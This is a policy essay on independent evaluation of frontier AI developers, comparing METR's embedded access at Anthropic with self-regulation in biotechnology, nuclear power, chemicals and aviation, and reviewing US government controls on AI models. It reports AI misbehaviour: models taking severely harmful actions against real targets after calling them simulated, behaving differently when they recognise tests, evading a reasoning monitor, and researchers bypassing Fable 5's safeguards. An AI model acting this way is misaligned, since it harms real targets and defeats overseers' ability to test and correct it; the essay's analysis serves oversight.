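It is harder to check a company's claim that a disaster is unlikely than to investigate an accident, because after an accident investigators at least know what they are looking for. Anthropic makes such a claim about misalignment, which occurs when a model acts against its developer's intentions, in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misbehaviour.

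Three METR researchers assessed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement may not apply to the next generation of models, because greater capability would remove the main reason for it.

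Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without seeing the records behind it. Still, that version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

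METR had much better access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. According to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Anthropic's redactions this time included some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk.

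Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, though he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. His second reason is a good one if a race is dangerous. But the redactions meant METR could disclose only part of what it had learned from its better access.

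### What embedded evaluators can do

Under Amodei's pacing plan, embedded evaluators would report incidents, check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, and help assess how it trains its models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started.

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it does not reveal the missing information. These terms followed hard bargaining. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over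 what outside reviewers could publish.

METR is the only evaluator with this much freedom. Anthropic is creating two lower levels of access. Evaluators at the bottom level carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level and is reviewing the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators at the middle level will see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic is also working with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

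OpenAI has promised a similar arrangement, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, and had run a pilot with embedded researchers by late October. It does not appear to have published comparable terms for a permanent team. Google and Meta have also had some outside scrutiny, having taken part with Anthropic and OpenAI in a February and March pilot that assessed the risks from AI agents the companies used internally, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

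Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some large banks. The two roles are most alike in their daily access and differ most in their legal power.

| | METR's team at Anthropic | Resident examiners at a large US bank |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal systems and staff, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | By law, all of the bank's affairs |
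| Duties | Check safety practices, report incidents, assess models and training | Check the bank's financial health and its compliance with the law |
| Publication | METR publishes its findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Findings normally stay confidential |
| Pay | METR takes no fee for risk assessments | A public agency pays them, often from fees on banks |
| Removal | Anthropic can withdraw access, since no law requires it | The bank cannot remove them |
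| Power | Publicity | The agency can fine the bank, order changes or remove its managers |

Embedded evaluators can tell the public more than bank examiners can, but they have far fewer people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," says Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. When Anthropic searched for further incidents, a first automated scan picked out 9.2 million records for closer inspection. Six people each reading one record a minute during normal working hours would need almost 13 years to finish. Anthropic used Claude to inspect them, and any evaluator would also have to rely on AI, with the problems that METR had at OpenAI.

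Legal power doesn't guarantee results either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors who could have forced it to act.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

METR refuses payment for risk assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. It does accept free use of companies' models, and used about $400,000 worth of credits on the Hugging Face investigation. These credits paid only for the analysis, so they are a smaller concern than METR's need for access.

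METR says in a footnote to its Hugging Face report that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it worried a bad experience would discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future accidents. It says these concerns affected some of its decisions while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. This shows that an evaluator can decline a company's money and still have a reason to soften its language.

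Some of METR's staff also have personal ties to the people they assess. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in the same research centre as some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. TheBlaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article in a conservative outlet, adds that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, a former housemate and colleague of Amodei. It also objects to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has many supporters in AI safety.

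One reply is that few people can assess a frontier model, and many of them know one another from working in the same small field. Excluding them all would leave evaluators who were independent but easy to mislead. Anthropic also says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR's record is a better defence. It said publicly that Anthropic's risk report was inadequate and that Anthropic's models might have crossed a warning threshold, while the company was preparing for an initial public offering. Friendship evidently didn't prevent METR from embarrassing Anthropic, but outsiders cannot know whether it left out or softened other criticisms.

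This record also does not resolve the objection, which Reuters attributes to experts, that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. An evaluator knows that a company could replace it with a friendlier one. Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This conclusion is right about METR's power but undervalues the information METR provides, which regulators, courts and investors can use even if METR cannot stop a model. The random assignment of evaluators and the common industry fund in Anthropic's own legislative proposal would do more to solve the problem than a ban on friendships.

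### Models that recognise a test

Even an evaluator with full access and no conflicts of interest could reach the wrong verdict if a model behaves differently when tested. Suppose an evaluator believes there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and the test catches a dangerous model 90% of the time and never fails a safe one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1%. But if a dangerous model recognises the test four times out of five and then behaves well, the test catches it only 18% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance of danger only to about 8%. Repeating the test helps little if the model keeps recognising it by the same signs.

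Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its risk assessment, that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. A related problem appeared in the incidents of 2026, when models justified attacks on real targets by describing them as simulated. When Anthropic built an artificial version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. If the targets were real, they might stop, or they might convince themselves that the targets were simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

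A model's own answers are not enough to verify what happened. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit that it might have caused harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic also found that one of its new monitoring systems, which reads models' written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. An evaluator who reads the same reasoning could make the same error.

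Small choices in the design of a test can also change its result. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's November warning that scores can depend on whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal what would happen because the company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

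Evaluators can reduce these problems by studying records of real work, where a model is less likely to treat the task as a test. They can also rerun an incident with altered evidence, as Anthropic did, or examine a model's internal activity for signs of doubt about what it is writing. None of these methods is reliable by itself, and evaluators can't use any of them if they can only send questions to a finished model.

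### What an evaluator would need to contradict a company

An evaluator must be able to choose its own evidence to dispute a company's account. OpenAI's first selection of records gave METR an incomplete picture, and METR could not run experiments on the model mainly responsible for the attack because OpenAI had restricted access to it. An evaluator would need access to that model, to unreleased models without their usual safeguards, and to records of training, monitoring and internal use. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

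Employees will not speak freely if they fear for their jobs. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after a dispute that was partly about contact with METR, which shows why permission to share information should be in writing and protected by law. California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report serious dangers, but it may not cover embedded evaluators, who are not the company's employees.

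An evaluator that publishes a serious finding could lose its access or face a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement. US trade-secret law protects people who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law. That protection does not extend to publishing the secret, and a company with a dangerous model may not have broken any law. Legislators could give evaluators a right to publish evidence of severe risk and prohibit companies from suing them or ending their access in response.

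Companies would still need to protect some details, such as how to get past a monitor or train a model faster. At present the company decides what falls within the agreed categories for redaction, and the evaluator can only complain. Instead, a public official with access to the full text could rule on disputed redactions under a short deadline. If an evaluator found that a company's monitors missed 40% of simulated attacks, the official could let the company remove the description of the attacks but not the 40% figure.

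## How self-regulation fared in other hazardous technologies

Evaluation that depends on a company's permission is new in AI, but other hazardous industries have relied on voluntary codes, peer inspection and delegated checks for decades. Biologists, nuclear operators, chemical manufacturers and an aircraft maker all played a large part in policing themselves, with very different results. Four questions help compare them with AI developers: who understood the danger, who would have been harmed by it, how hard the firms were competing, and what could happen to a firm that broke the rules.

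### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They usually used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some feared that bacteria carrying tumour-virus genes could escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford asked scientists to postpone two kinds of experiment, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The first kind made bacteria resistant to drugs that their species did not already resist. The second joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy.

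About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. No accident had happened, so they had little evidence about the risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, gave this lack of evidence as the reason for caution. The scientists agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated danger. The safest of these experiments needed little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating, while the riskiest needed air locks, showers and bacteria whose growth could be confined to the laboratory. Some experiments still had to wait, including any with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

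The scheme resembles an AI company's safety framework, except that scientists from many laboratories agreed on the levels. The people who would have been infected if a disease had escaped had no part in setting them. Yi notes that the organisers kept military uses and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and did not invite a biologist who wanted to discuss who should control the technology.

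The agreement did not last long without enforcement. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recalls that its hold on scientists was weakening by 1976. He then directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, which issued formal guidelines that June. Other federal agencies also adopted them. A laboratory that ignores the guidelines can lose its grants, according to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. Under an NIH notice (2002), the guidelines also cover privately funded recombinant DNA research at any institution that receives NIH support for such research.

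Companies without federal grants did not have to follow the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson counts 12 bills to regulate DNA research in the Congress of 1977–78, and a committee of federal agencies concluded that only a new law could cover everyone. Scientists lobbied hard against the bills. Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982) reports that none reached a vote of the full House or Senate, and that most companies chose to comply with the guidelines anyway. The gap remained in May 2025, when the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) asked officials for a strategy to control dangerous biological research that receives no federal money.

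Competition strained the rules almost immediately. In November 1974, during the moratorium, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed Berg's letter. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and it joined a race to clone the insulin gene. Yi describes how, in early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, a rival in that race, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They kept working with the results after discovering the breach and destroyed them only later.

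Genentech legally avoided the strictest NIH rules by building an insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying natural human DNA. The NIH had mainly worried about unknown fragments of natural DNA, so its guidelines had steered the company towards a method that avoided that hazard. An AI rule could do the same if it made a safer design cheaper to use than a dangerous one.

*Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter et al., 2016) takes the history of the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. This seems right for scientists who depended on grants. However, the danger was smaller than they had feared. By 1981 the NIH had exempted work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80% of studies used. The scientists paused before anyone was hurt and relaxed the rules as evidence came in, but they never had to tighten them while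 a profitable industry was growing.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

American nuclear regulation began with a conflict of interest inside the government. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting nuclear power and making it safe. In 1965 the commission shelved a study that predicted far more deaths from a severe accident than the commission's published estimate, and it didn't release the work until 1973. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 divided the commission's work between a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing and safety, and a separate agency, which took over research and development.

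The split did not ensure that operators learned from incidents at other plants. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the cooling water, but they recovered in time. In March 1979 the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where part of the reactor core melted. The Davis-Besse incident could have taught the operators there what to do, but nobody had passed the lesson on to them.

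Nine months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which collects such lessons and inspects every plant with teams that include experienced staff from other utilities. INPO grades each plant, and its president has presented the grades to the utilities' chief executives as a group, so that they could all see whose plants were worst. The utilities' own insurer required membership, which made leaving expensive.

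Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* draws on more than 100 interviews to explain how this system changed an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. The title refers to the utilities' position after 1979, when another accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against them all. The utilities also shared the financial risk, because a 1975 law required every reactor owner to contribute if a large accident exceeded the responsible utility's insurance. But the law capped the industry's total liability, so the public would have borne any losses above the cap.

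Peer pressure had other advantages in this industry. Most utilities were regional monopolies whose prices state officials set, so a utility could share a safety improvement without losing customers to its neighbours. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* summarises Rees's explanation, which also includes the small number of firms and the NRC's role as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice shared its assessment of a member with the NRC, which then made its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. A chief executive who ignored a private warning from INPO therefore had good reason to fear a public order from the NRC.

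The NRC tightened its own rules at the same time, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement to credit to INPO. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives more credit to protesters, new regulations and tougher enforcement, and argues that safety culture declined after Congress turned against regulation in the 1990s. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant with the stuck valve in 1977, found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid and left only a thin inner lining. The damage had grown for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

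### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry had a similar reason to act together. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care, which all its members had to join.

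King and Lenox describe a detailed code with almost no enforcement. It contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. For example, a company had to reduce its waste continually but could decide by how much. Members graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check. By the time of the study, the association had never expelled anyone for falling short. One of its board members called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was partly responsible for the weak enforcement, since it often limits the penalties that competitors may impose on one another.

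Federal law required manufacturers to report their toxic emissions every year, so King and Lenox could test whether the programme worked. They followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry, then calculated whether its company was improving faster or more slowly than others.

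The study found no evidence that Responsible Care members improved faster than non-members. In two of its four models, members improved more slowly, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. The difference was not statistically significant in the other two models, which controlled for lasting differences between companies or plants. Those models relied on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so they were less able to detect an effect. The evidence that Responsible Care made members worse is therefore weak, but there is good evidence that it did not noticeably speed up their progress.

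Companies that polluted more than similar firms were also more likely to belong to the programme. King and Lenox suggest that membership protected poor performers by giving them the same reputation for care as good ones. Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half, and someone who saw only this fall might have credited the programme. AI companies' reports of progress since they adopted safety frameworks call for similar caution, because without a comparison group, readers cannot separate the effect of the frameworks from changes that would have happened anyway.

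The study is limited because it measured routine emissions rather than accidents, and because members may have reported their pollution more honestly than other companies did. 3E, a trade publication, states that members of the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, are three times safer than other chemical companies. This could be true without contradicting King and Lenox, because it concerns safety rather than emissions and covers a later period. It also doesn't show whether membership makes companies safer or safer companies join.

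### Boeing's role in approving its own aircraft

Aircraft makers do much of the work of showing that they have followed safety rules, though they do not write the rules themselves. Under a programme required by Congress, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of its certification work to manufacturers, as Good Morning America explained. At Boeing, employees known as authorized representatives checked designs on the FAA's behalf. They knew the aircraft far better than most government inspectors could, an advantage that AI companies also cite, but they depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotions.

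The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had added MCAS because larger engines changed how the plane handled. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if regulators required that training. Fully discussing MCAS with the FAA could therefore have cost Boeing a lot of money.

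Airbus was meanwhile selling a more efficient version of its competing jet. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the MAX as a case of competitive pressure defeating self-regulation, and most of the evidence supports this. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to an unexpected MCAS activation within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing was not required to tell the FAA about this and did not, a decision that congressional investigators called inexcusable, as Business Jet Traveler reported. In 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside the company but did not pass them to the FAA.

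The regulator failed too. The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames the 737 MAX crashes on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" as well as on Boeing's engineers and managers. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) reports that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the plane "was compliant and not safe". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report without the Republicans, but the report's account of what Boeing's employees knew rests largely on the company's internal documents.

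The United States grounded the MAX for 20 months, and the crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Boeing had just as much to lose as the AI executives who sometimes argue that they have too much at stake to be careless. Boeing's managers could see the cost of training pilots immediately, while a crash would cost much more but seemed unlikely. In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over who could act as its representatives.

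### The conditions under which it worked

| | DNA research | Nuclear plants after 1979 | Chemical plants | Boeing's 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would one firm's accident hurt the others? | Yes, by making strict laws more likely | Yes, through lost trust, closures and shared liability | Yes, through public opinion | Only partly; Airbus could gain sales |
| How strong was competition? | Strong, especially once biotechnology firms appeared | Weak | Strong | Very strong |
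| Who could punish a violation? | Public funders, but only their own grantees | The NRC, often after pressure from INPO | The association could expel members but did not | The FAA, which relied on Boeing for information |
| Could outsiders compare performance? | Only roughly | Yes | Yes, for emissions | Only with evidence from Boeing |
| Result | Mostly held, with some breaches | Safety improved | No sign of faster improvement | Two crashes |

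Self-regulation did best in nuclear power, where all four conditions were favourable. Four cases cannot show which condition mattered most, but the failures show that some were not enough on their own. Chemical companies shared a reputation and published comparable figures, but this was not enough without penalties. The FAA could have refused to certify Boeing's plane, but this power was of little use while Boeing controlled much of the evidence. King and Lenox conclude that effective self-regulation probably needs "informed outsiders" who can impose penalties. FINRA, the brokers' regulator described earlier, can impose them, while the White House accord on AI provides neither a common inspector nor a penalty.

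Frontier AI only partly meets the first condition. A terrible accident at one developer would probably bring strict regulation for all of them, but the incidents so far have been too mild for one company's failure to threaten the others. The Three Mile Island accident destroyed a reactor and cost about $1 billion to clean up, but after the attack on Hugging Face, customers still rushed to buy OpenAI's next model. A developer could even gain customers from a rival's accident. Foreign companies that release open-weight models have even less reason to worry about the reputation of American developers.

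The small number of frontier AI developers makes self-regulation easier. Suppose that a precaution costs one company $5 million and saves its industry $50 million in lost trust, shared equally among all the firms. One of 1,500 chemical companies would get back about $33,000, and one of 50 nuclear utilities would get back $1 million, so neither would pay for the precaution alone. One of five AI developers would get back $10 million and should pay for it even if nobody else did. This free-rider problem, discussed in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004), is less severe in a small industry. But this incentive comes only from the industry's own losses, so it doesn't extend to precautions that mainly protect outsiders.

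AI also lacks an equivalent of the NRC. The US government's use of export controls against Anthropic showed that it can act, but it had published no safety standard setting out what developers should avoid. The NRC's threat was useful to INPO partly because utilities knew they could lose their licences for poor operation. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model is closer to the NRC's power over licences, but the Commission had not used it by early December.

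The NIH's method would be harder to copy. Its penalty worked because a biologist without grants could rarely keep a laboratory running, but frontier developers earn billions from private customers. Governments could still make safety rules a condition of public contracts or of access to subsidised computing. A company with enough private business could refuse, though, just as biotechnology companies could legally ignore the guidelines.

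The comparison with nuclear inspection is weakest for the models themselves. American power reactors use two basic designs, and INPO could compare them by counting unplanned shutdowns or measuring workers' exposure to radiation. A reactor changes little between inspections and does not perform better because an inspector is watching. Developers replace frontier models every few months, so an inspection every two years, roughly INPO's schedule, could miss several generations. Some models also recognise tests and can behave better during them.

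Companies' practices are easier to compare than their models. An inspector could ask each developer what share of its internal agents' work it monitors, how long it takes to stop a dangerous training run, and how many employees can copy the model weights. Incident reports would also be useful, even before anyone agreed on how to measure a model's danger. For example, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted the search that uncovered Anthropic's incidents. INPO exists largely to help companies routinely learn from each other's incidents, and AI companies could start copying it without a law.

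AI developers would find it much harder to copy the utilities' lack of competition. A utility that told its neighbours how to prevent an accident gave up nothing, whereas an AI developer's safety methods may reveal how it trains its models. The early biotechnology industry had a similar problem. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of Congress, reported in 1981 that some firms preferred trade secrets to patents because they hoped to get and stay ahead of competitors. A shared AI inspector would need to collect such secrets without passing them to rivals. It could remove the commercial details before circulating a lesson, but companies would have to trust it to do so.

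Boeing's case is the most relevant to who should inspect AI developers. METR's embedded team at Anthropic has an advantage over Boeing's authorized representatives because its members don't work for the company they inspect and can publish what they find. The FAA had an advantage over METR because it could refuse to approve a plane. Combining these advantages would require a public agency that employs people able to understand the evidence and protects them from managers who want to please the company. They would need that protection because FAA managers overruled experts at the agency who objected to some of Boeing's decisions.

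## Can governments be trusted with more power over AI?

Public regulators can fail too, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX, so evidence that AI companies cannot restrain themselves doesn't show that a government would do better. A government might use its power arbitrarily, serve the companies it regulates, lack the skill to judge their models, or race other governments. Much of the evidence about governments comes from the United States, where officials began controlling the release of frontier models in 2026, before Congress had passed a law on how they should do it.

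### The export controls of June 2026

On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on early government access to the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so a company could not sue just because officials had ignored the order.

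Ten days later the Commerce Department forced two models off the market by other means. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and had given a few cybersecurity partners Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive reported this to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

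On 12 June the US government sent Anthropic a letter barring all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The letter gave no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

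The government had reason to worry. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the best human experts, and anyone who fully removed Fable 5's safeguards would have the same ability. Officials who wait for proof of such a danger may act too late. One White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which strongly criticizes the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate.

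However, the evidence for this danger looks weak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

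The Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about new ways around its safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

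Commerce Department officials had never before treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* explains that the letter relied on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a licensing scheme with no plausible basis in statute. But the letter cited a statute, and Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate, so no court tested that argument during the 19 days the models were unavailable.

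A company may give in to an order like this even if it would win in court. Suppose a suspension costs a developer $20 million a day and a court needs 180 days to rule. Waiting would cost $3.6 billion, so the developer would save money by accepting a condition that costs $1 billion. The James Madison Institute warns that officials could use this leverage to extract concessions, at first for good purposes and later to restrict speech. Anthropic's known concessions all concerned security. OpenAI, which had just seen this happen to a rival, agreed in late June to the government's request to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and released the model widely only after the administration approved in July.

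The Atlantic Council's proposal borrows from American law on sanctions and foreign investment. Before suspending a widely used model, officials would have to make a written finding of broad, continuing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. The time limit would have made no difference in June, because the ban ended in less than 30 days, but the written finding might have, because the department would have had to explain what Fable 5 could do that other models could not.

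### The unpublished testing framework

The administration finished its framework for voluntary testing by the start of August. It told a handful of invited companies that it would not publish the document, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* adds that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still could not establish which models the framework covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on American companies for access to their models.

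A nonprofit sued for the documents on 1 September, as described in Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement later that month, but the administration then withheld the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The White House says some of its tests involve classified information, and that it has no duty to publicize everything else (reported in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The first point is reasonable, because publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could teach attackers something and let developers train their models to pass it. But the government can keep the tests secret and still disclose what they assess. Homeland Security Newswire's *The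 White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the government could safely publish its definition of a covered model and its criteria for judging one. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether a model passed on its merits or because of its developer's connections in the White House.

Drug regulation provides a precedent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its scientific reviews of the new drugs it approves, after removing trade secrets. Doctors can see why the agency approved a drug, and companies developing later drugs can see what evidence they will need.

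### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the military's classified networks, and had a $200 million contract. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials usually reserve for foreign adversaries. The department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and prohibited contractors from using them in department work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

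There is a democratic argument for the Pentagon's position. Elected legislators and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and a private supplier that builds its own limits into a model gives itself a veto over their decisions. Commanders also need to know that a tool will carry out lawful orders. The argument resembles Volker Türk's objection to companies deciding for everyone which risks to accept. Anthropic answers that its models could enable surveillance or armed drones that it considers dangerous, and that it is entitled to decide what it sells. In this dispute the company wanted more restrictions on AI than the government did, so public control is not always the more cautious option.

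The Pentagon could have ended the disagreement by switching to another supplier. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work within about a day of the government's move against Anthropic. The supply-chain label went much further, because it also pressed other companies to drop Anthropic's products.

Two courts have since disagreed about it, partly because the Pentagon used two statutes. In August a federal judge in California set aside one designation, ruling that the statute covers sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier's honest enforcement of its contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the judge found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority accepted that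 Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulating the product. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so it seems the same reasoning could apply to any of them if the Pentagon objected to their refusals. A government that wants safer models should not expose developers to legal risk for training models to refuse.

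Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

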